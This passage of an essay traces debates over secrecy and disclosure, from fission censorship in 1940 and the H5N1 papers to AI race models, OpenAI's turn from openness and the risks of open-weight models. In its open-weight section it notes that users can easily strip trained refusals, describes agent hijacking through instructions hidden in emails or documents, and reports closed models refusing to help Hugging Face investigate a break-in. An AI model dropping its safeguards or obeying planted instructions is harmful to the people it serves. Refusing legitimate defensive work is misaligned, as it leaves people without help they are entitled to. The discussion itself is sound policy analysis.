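Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a reactor. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

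In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of the same process. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used the controversy to win support for a committee that would examine papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

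Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had to persuade only the editors of a few American journals, not a rival abroad. He protected researchers' careers by promising to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

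The committee could not stop others from having the same ideas. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to his government that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

### The graphite result

Reactors that run on natural uranium need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works but was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work too. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

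In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same quantity and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That now looks like an exaggeration. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe's graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The main problem was boron. Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but some of the boron escaped during burning, so he blamed the carbon. Nobody understood this loss of boron until the 1950s.

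Bothe was still right that the graphite available to him was impractical for a reactor. American manufacturers used exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe would have learned from the American figure that carbon itself was not the problem, and the Germans might then have searched harder for a purer source. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, discovered the boron contamination within months, and the programme still chose heavy water.

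The secrecy had a drawback for the Allies as well. Joliot's colleagues, who were also committed to heavy water, escaped to England in 1940, and the British adopted their view that carbon was an unlikely choice. Fermi's result could have corrected that view too.

### What the silence told Stalin

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals did not mention fission. He correctly guessed that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and he urged Stalin to act. Pais (1990) describes the letter in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*.

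The letter's effect is uncertain. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought only that it may have played some role in reviving the project later that year. Soviet intelligence had known since September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's research. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The letter may have made those reports easier to believe, because it came from a physicist who had reached the same conclusion from a library.

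Bostrom lists as a general danger of concealment that an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Breit's committee allowed some harmless papers to be published, but evidently too few to hide the disappearance of papers on fission, which had filled the journals in 1939.

The Americans made a smaller mistake of this kind after the war. The first edition of Smyth's report included a sentence about an effect that had nearly stopped the first large reactors from working. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it in the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the later edition. Someone in Moscow had compared the two editions, and the deletion had revealed that the sentence was important.

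### What secrecy delayed and what spies saved

Security officers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, listened to telephone calls and read the scientists' mail. As Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*, they caught no spies there, although Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed information to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a committed communist, and Hall, who was 19 when he decided to spy, later said he had been worried about the balance of power. The shared purpose that had helped Breit did not protect the project from spying by an ally, because the physicists who opposed Hitler did not all hold the same view of Stalin. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, has said he knows of no case in which German or Japanese spies learned anything about the bomb.

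Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb and explained how to set it off by compressing its core. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949. Holloway's research suggests that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so the spies saved them perhaps two or three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved well, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves.

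After the war many scientists said that the bomb's only real secret was that it could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. A CIA history of the agency's failure to predict the Soviet test calls the certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage". But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, expected other countries to get the bomb eventually, and wanted to make it slower and more expensive for them to develop. By that standard, secrecy worked to some extent, and would have worked better without the spies.

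Secrecy was also more effective because the bomb's materials were hard to produce. Most of the work went into making enriched uranium or plutonium, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project. A terrorist group with Fuchs's sketch would still have been unable to make the material for a bomb.

In 1946, after the war had ended, the US Army agreed to release useful scientific information where this would not endanger national security (APS News, 2024). Physicists could then publish some of the work they had held back.

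### Wiener refuses to share his missile work

Unlike Szilard, who wanted to keep knowledge from an enemy government, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wanted to keep it from his own. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked for a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener (1947) published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

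He did not favour secrecy in general. He thought that if the military's wartime restrictions continued in peacetime, scientists would lose all responsibility for their work and science would eventually die. "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate," he wrote.

Wiener knew the company could get the paper from the government, and called his refusal a protest for form's sake. His promise not to publish future work that militarists might misuse could have had more effect, but only if few other mathematicians were able and willing to do the same work. Wiener's letter may have mattered more as an example. He published it so that other scientists would think about what they would do in his position.

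### The avian influenza papers

Biologists have sometimes acted together before doing dangerous work. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, the editors of a group of journals agreed to screen papers for this danger and seek outside advice.

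The hardest test of this approach came in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of H5N1 avian influenza that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

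In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to arrange private access for people who needed the details. The next month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

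In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, mostly of influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It voted for full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

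The board had reasons to reconsider. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and supporters argued that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them.

By then, withholding the papers would also have been much harder than Breit's task in 1940. Breit had started while important results were still unpublished, most of the physicists feared the same enemy, and he needed only the cooperation of American journals. In 2011 two teams had already finished their experiments, Fouchier had spoken about his at a conference, and reviewers and officials had seen the manuscripts. The scientists also disagreed about whether the main danger was a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a natural pandemic for which the world was unprepared. Someone who feared a natural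 pandemic would think secrecy deprived defenders of information.

No known attack has used the papers. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skills to use them and such an attack would be rare in any case. The dispute persuaded the US government to intervene before there were results to suppress. From 2013, it reviewed some proposed H5N1 experiments before deciding whether to fund them.

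### Warnings that inspire attackers

Drexler had assumed that if he could imagine abuses of nanotechnology, others could too. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, is some evidence against this. He wrote that the group's members had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy these were to make. Al-Qaeda then recruited scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. Journalists found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in 2001.

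This is a clear case of an attention hazard. By raising the alarm, officials and experts told al-Qaeda that biological weapons deserved its attention. They revealed no method, and the idea of such weapons was already centuries old.

The harm seems to have been small, since al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had started a biological programme around 1990 and also failed, despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists. Some groups will think of such weapons without help, and the idea alone helps them little. But warning about these weapons becomes more dangerous as they become easier to make.

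People who want money for defences have an incentive to stress how easy an attack would be, which is what interested al-Zawahiri. They could often leave that detail out and still explain why hospitals need vaccines or better disease surveillance.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, publicised a danger that few people had considered. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. In *Science*, the group recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse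 to pay for attempts.

Silence about mirror bacteria would have been a poor strategy. The people most likely to build one were well-meaning biologists, including some who had hoped to do so themselves before they helped write the warning. Nobody could ask them to stop without telling them why. The idea of mirror life was already public, and nobody was close to making it.

Any hostile government or group could also learn from the warning that a mirror bacterium might be an extremely destructive weapon. Officials made the same mistake with al-Qaeda, and the possible harm here is far greater. But an attacker would need years of difficult research that nobody has completed, and could not expect to protect their own side. Publishing the warning was probably right, provided that the years of warning lead to effective restrictions.

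The debate in 2026 is mostly about what those restrictions should cover. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agrees. Ireland adds that mirror life is proving harder to prevent than one might expect, partly because mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing to ban or at least heavily restrict research towards mirror organisms. In November, Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, described policy discussions as still emerging and estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

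A rule against building a complete mirror bacterium would permit most of the useful chemistry, but it would also let researchers develop and publish many of the steps towards one. Each step would increase the number of people able to finish the work, and the least cautious of them could then build one even if everyone else chose not to. A stricter rule would have to stop some of this research earlier, while it still looks harmless and may be medically valuable.

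## Openness, races between developers and concentrated power

When an AI developer publishes an advance, its competitors can use it too. They may not want to harm anyone, but they could still cause a catastrophe by rushing. In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom saw this as the main danger.

He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls such an AI to use it for the common good.

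### Bostrom's argument

In the near term, Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people benefit from the best existing methods. He was less sure about the effect on new research, because companies may invest less if they cannot keep their ideas secret. His best guess was that a developer who published more would speed up progress.

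Openness becomes more dangerous as developers get close to very advanced AI. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leading developer has built a powerful system but needs another six months to add and test safety controls. If the developer is a year ahead, it can do this work and still be first, but if it is only a month ahead, it has to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. It has a similar choice if the controls make its AI less useful, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

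A close race also makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of AI to itself. Elon Musk gave this reason for helping to found OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubted this would make the world safer. If developers all use the same published design, their AIs may share the same flaw. A world with many independent powers would also be in danger if some technology, perhaps nanotechnology, made attack much easier than defence.

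Openness could even help a small group take control, because publishing ideas reduces a larger team's advantage. Suppose an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each, and so a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A team of seven equally good researchers has a 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% chance of finding each idea and a 14% chance of finding all three, about 140 times the lone researcher's chance. If other people publish two of the ideas, the team is only about five times as likely as the lone researcher to find the third.

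Openness does less to spread power if AI also requires enormous amounts of computing. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. At that price, publishing the science mostly helps other rich companies and governments, and doesn't spread power as widely as Musk hoped.

### What Bostrom would publish

Bostrom gave a separate verdict for each kind of information:

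- Safety techniques: publish them, as long as they don't reveal too much else.
- Goals, plans and governance: publish them. Developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to hurry.
- Capabilities and forecasts: doubtful. They help society prepare and show governments when to step in, but they may intensify the race.
- Science and source code: publish them while very advanced AI is still far off, because they will have spread by the time it arrives anyway. Near the end, publication could remove the leader's chance to pause.
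- Data: much the same as science and code, except that some data sets contain private information.

A developer could therefore start out open and become secretive later. But Bostrom noted that this would defeat one of the main purposes of openness, because a developer who can stop sharing at any time has made no real commitment to share the most valuable AI.

His answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and a superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. If so, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by nearly one percentage point. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should accept the delay for a far smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. Openness looks better to the first person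 because it may bring AI sooner and a closer race may spread the benefits more widely.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, described such a race mathematically. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is the importance of capability. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.
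- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

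If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth s, so the team's expected gain is sε/2. But it would win about half the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain is never larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety.

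Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The leader can choose s = 0.4 without risking defeat, because its rival could draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, it would accept 90%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

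If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it must cut safety to have much chance, and the average risk is 33%. Applying the same formulas to other cases, again with μ = 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
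| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Publishing science may shrink the leader's advantage. In the two-team example with known capabilities, when the lead is less than 1, each 0.1 reduction adds ten percentage points to the risk. Publishing capabilities lets teams see how close the race is, which usually raises the risk. It can also lower it. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's.

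### What the result depends on

In the model's safest case, teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was effectively true, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so that case no longer applies, and the useful comparison is between the last two rows of the table. The difference between them is modest for two teams and almost zero for five.

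Several other assumptions make the race in the model more dangerous: the winner takes everything, safety precautions always slow a team down, and teams choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. The figures for e = 1 also depend on a team being no happier with a rival's success than with a disaster, which seems too extreme for most companies, especially if the disaster could kill their own staff. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that trust would reduce enmity and that secrecy could make trust harder to build, but trust has no direct role in their model.

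In more recent models, developers can respond to each other, which makes information more useful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

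*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second model by the same two economists, lets firms pause until safety research catches up and then continue. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. AI companies make decisions over years and watch each other closely, so this model seems more realistic than one with a single choice of safety level, though it still includes only two firms.

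Other models differ on whether self-interest can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear that someone else will get there first keeps everyone racing, however large the potential catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses a safe race can still keep part of the benefits, and self-interest could lead both countries to accept a moratorium.

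Competition policy involves a similar conflict between safety and shared power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's resources among more firms puts more emphasis on speed. Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore spread power but make the race more dangerous.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players who fell behind made less safe choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. An unsafe choice also put only the player's own payoff at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

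### Alexander's careless scientist

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's original plan within days of the organisation's launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers will join her. But if she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral, or anyone even more careless, can download it and switch on the AI while she is still testing.

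Alexander admitted that his argument depends on two assumptions: that AI will go very quickly from well below human intelligence to far above it (a "hard takeoff"), and that such an AI would be hard to control. He thought OpenAI's plan would make much more sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

AI has improved greatly since 2015, but it has done so over years and at several companies, so the first assumption looks weaker than it did. A sudden jump is still possible if AI takes over most AI research. The argument also assumes that Dr. Good is ahead. If Dr. Amoral is ahead, secrecy mainly protects him from people who might stop him. Alexander expected the government to restrain any company that became too powerful, but it can't do that in time if it doesn't know what the company has built.

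### How OpenAI became less open

At OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Somebody soon sent Alexander's essay to Musk, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever answered it in an email on 2 January 2016. He warned that, in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

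Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued the company. Musk now complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

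Sutskever had a serious safety reason for the change, though it relied on the same assumptions as Alexander's essay. He also thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", so OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to attract staff. Secrecy later suited a company that needed billions from investors. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the change was for safety and how much was for profit, and they have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits.

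### Krakovna's compromise

Krakovna wanted a mixture of openness and secrecy because she thought either extreme was very bad. She considered it extremely unsafe to publish all the code for a human-level AI before thorough testing, but impractical to publish none, since researchers want recognition and want others to be able to repeat their work. She proposed that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

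She also admitted that it is hard to check how much a company really shares, so careless companies could ignore the guidelines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that they work in the long term.

Her suggestion that developers publish the code for an AI's goals fits today's models less well, because they acquire much of their behaviour in training. A company can publish the goals it intended without showing that the model has them, so outside researchers also need to test the model.

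### The case against secret projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause a race that somebody careless would win. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). By AGI he meant an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task.

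Kokotajlo estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to build more powerful systems. A few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would have strong incentives to believe that all was well.

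Even if the AI was safe, this small group would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo had once hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but he now thought that even they might be tempted to abuse their power, for example to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had already made.

He also came to believe that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, so announcing a breakthrough would not speed them up much, and that China would probably find out anyway. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

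He wanted companies to promise not to build AGI in secret and to accept rules that would make it hard to do so. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would:

- publish its best internal results
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring
- publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the models do not endanger the public
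- let employees criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission

Kokotajlo thought this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into the safety case. He did not want terrorists to have the weights, but he accepted that hostile groups would learn some things sooner.

His claim about rivals is the weakest part of the argument. The Chinese government may have good spies inside American companies, but another American company may not, so it could learn a lot from an announcement. Even a company that is working as fast as it can might change direction after learning which approach had succeeded. This is a strong reason to withhold training methods, but a much weaker one to withhold a safety case.

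*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between developers would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks properly. If so, waiting until the race is over to inform the public would mean informing them after the most important decisions had been made.

### Protecting the leader's secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, and others want the leading American laboratories to be secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. Otherwise, a rival government may steal what a company refuses to publish. Security staff at leading companies have told Kokotajlo that Chinese intelligence has probably got in already.

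Good security could preserve the lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer would need. But the developer still has to use that lead for safety, as Drexler wanted his leading force to do. Strict security also lets fewer people check the work, and Kantrowitz would expect a secret laboratory to get worse at correcting its mistakes over time.

### Telling the public, governments and rivals

The public, governments and rival companies need different information. The public needs to know what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and how companies decide whether to release them. A government may also need to test an unreleased model or read confidential reports. Rivals gain mostly from designs and training methods, which the public rarely needs. But rivals can also see anything a company publishes.

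Some recent disclosures avoid revealing designs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in 2026 that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. These figures could show the public that people were losing control of the research, without revealing how to train a model.

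OpenAI and Anthropic then published figures they had long treated as highly sensitive. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training makes it more useful. He suggested that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own graph in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

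凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic's graph included three unreleased models. The newest, from November, was considerably more capable than anything Anthropic had released. It also quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, fewer than people often assumed. A regulator relying on outside estimates of computing power could have misjudged how quickly these models were improving.

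Rivals can read the same graphs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that learns it is only slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the same information makes a pause easier to sustain, because companies can see whether others are cheating. Publishing the graphs is therefore safer if companies have agreed on limits. Companies have shown some interest in such limits. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

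Companies can tell a government more than they tell the public. Axios reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government test their powerful models (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

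Private arrangements with a government can favour some companies over others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would see the Trump administration's secret review framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, critics told Nolan (2026) that officials might be quietly deciding who would get a head start. Publishing the general rules would give smaller companies a fairer chance without revealing any company's model.

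Independent evaluators can also see confidential evidence and report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. METR was free to disclose Anthropic's redactions to its November report. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

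A company can stop inviting evaluators whenever it likes, so voluntary access is least reliable when the company has something to hide. Amodei notes that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but he now wants binding rules as well. He compares advanced AI models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests. An inspector with legal powers could examine a model that its developer would rather hide, without requiring the developer to show its design to rivals. The inspectors would need to publish their standards and main findings, or the public would have to trust another small group working in secret.

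## Open-weight AI models

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers, but if the company has published the weights, the order does not affect copies others have downloaded. This problem became much more urgent in 2026, when open-weight models began turning software flaws into working attacks only a few months after the best closed models did.

### What the weights give away

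The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for AI whose developers publish the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. With the weights alone, people can run a model and adapt it with their own data, but they cannot fully investigate why it gives a particular answer. The research institute Ai2 published its Olmo model in full, which allowed researchers to add new information to the training data and observe how the model memorised and forgot it.

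Downloading a model's weights does not provide the computing power to run it. *GLM-5.3*, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to its page on the sharing site Hugging Face. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. Users without suitable machines have to rent them or pay another company to run the model.

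Most open-weight models also come with a licence. Some developers add conditions, but these are unlikely to stop a criminal. Lambert (2026) listed such conditions in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to the model. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review, but only above a $10 billion threshold.

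### Why weights differ from a paper

A paper's readers still have to build and train a model themselves, whereas someone who downloads the weights has the finished product.

The developer also loses control of most of its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that screening and monitoring work only while the developer controls access to the model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can often reverse them easily. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot ban a user, repair a weakness in every copy or take the model back.

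Some safeguards should survive the publication of a model's weights because users want to keep them. One is resistance to agent hijacking, in which a criminal hides instructions in an email or document to make somebody else's AI agent do harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.3's predecessor, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none succeeded. An honest owner has every reason to keep this protection, while a criminal seeking help with an attack would want to remove the model's refusals.

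Published weights can also be trained further. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and attributes all of the improvement to additional training. Z.ai reports that this training raised the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Another group with enough skill and money could have started from the same weights. Testing a model on the day of its release can therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

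Permanence is useful to honest users too. AISI points out that a developer cannot change or discontinue an open model, and that users can run it privately, without sending data to the developer. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

### Marginal risk depends on the alternative

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds, which depends on what attackers can already use. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was therefore a large advance over Kimi K3 but added nothing new compared with Mythos 5. Kimi K3 was a criminal's real alternative, because Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos 5.

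Marginal risk also depends on how soon somebody else will publish an equally capable model. Suppose a new model lets attackers do 3 more units of harm a month. Releasing it adds 12 units of harm if a rival will publish an equivalent four months later anyway, but only 3 if the rival will do so one month later.

This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can mislead a whole industry. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, even though together they have raised the expected harm by 63%. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what decision the whole field should make would help avoid this mistake, but it is difficult to follow when the field includes competing companies in two rival countries.

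A complete estimate of the harm from a release must subtract the harm the release prevents. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. This benefit is probably larger for hacking, where defenders can repair the flaws a model finds, than for biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check the answers' accuracy, so this shows weaker refusals but not necessarily a greater ability to help an attacker.

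### How far open models trail

In its July report, AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It gave the models 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, eight usually required more than ten years of experience, and the other 44 were in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) per attempt.

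AISI also let the models attack simulated computer networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines in a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and compared their release dates. CAISI made its own comparison for GLM-5.2, with different tests:

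| Open model | Test | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all abilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

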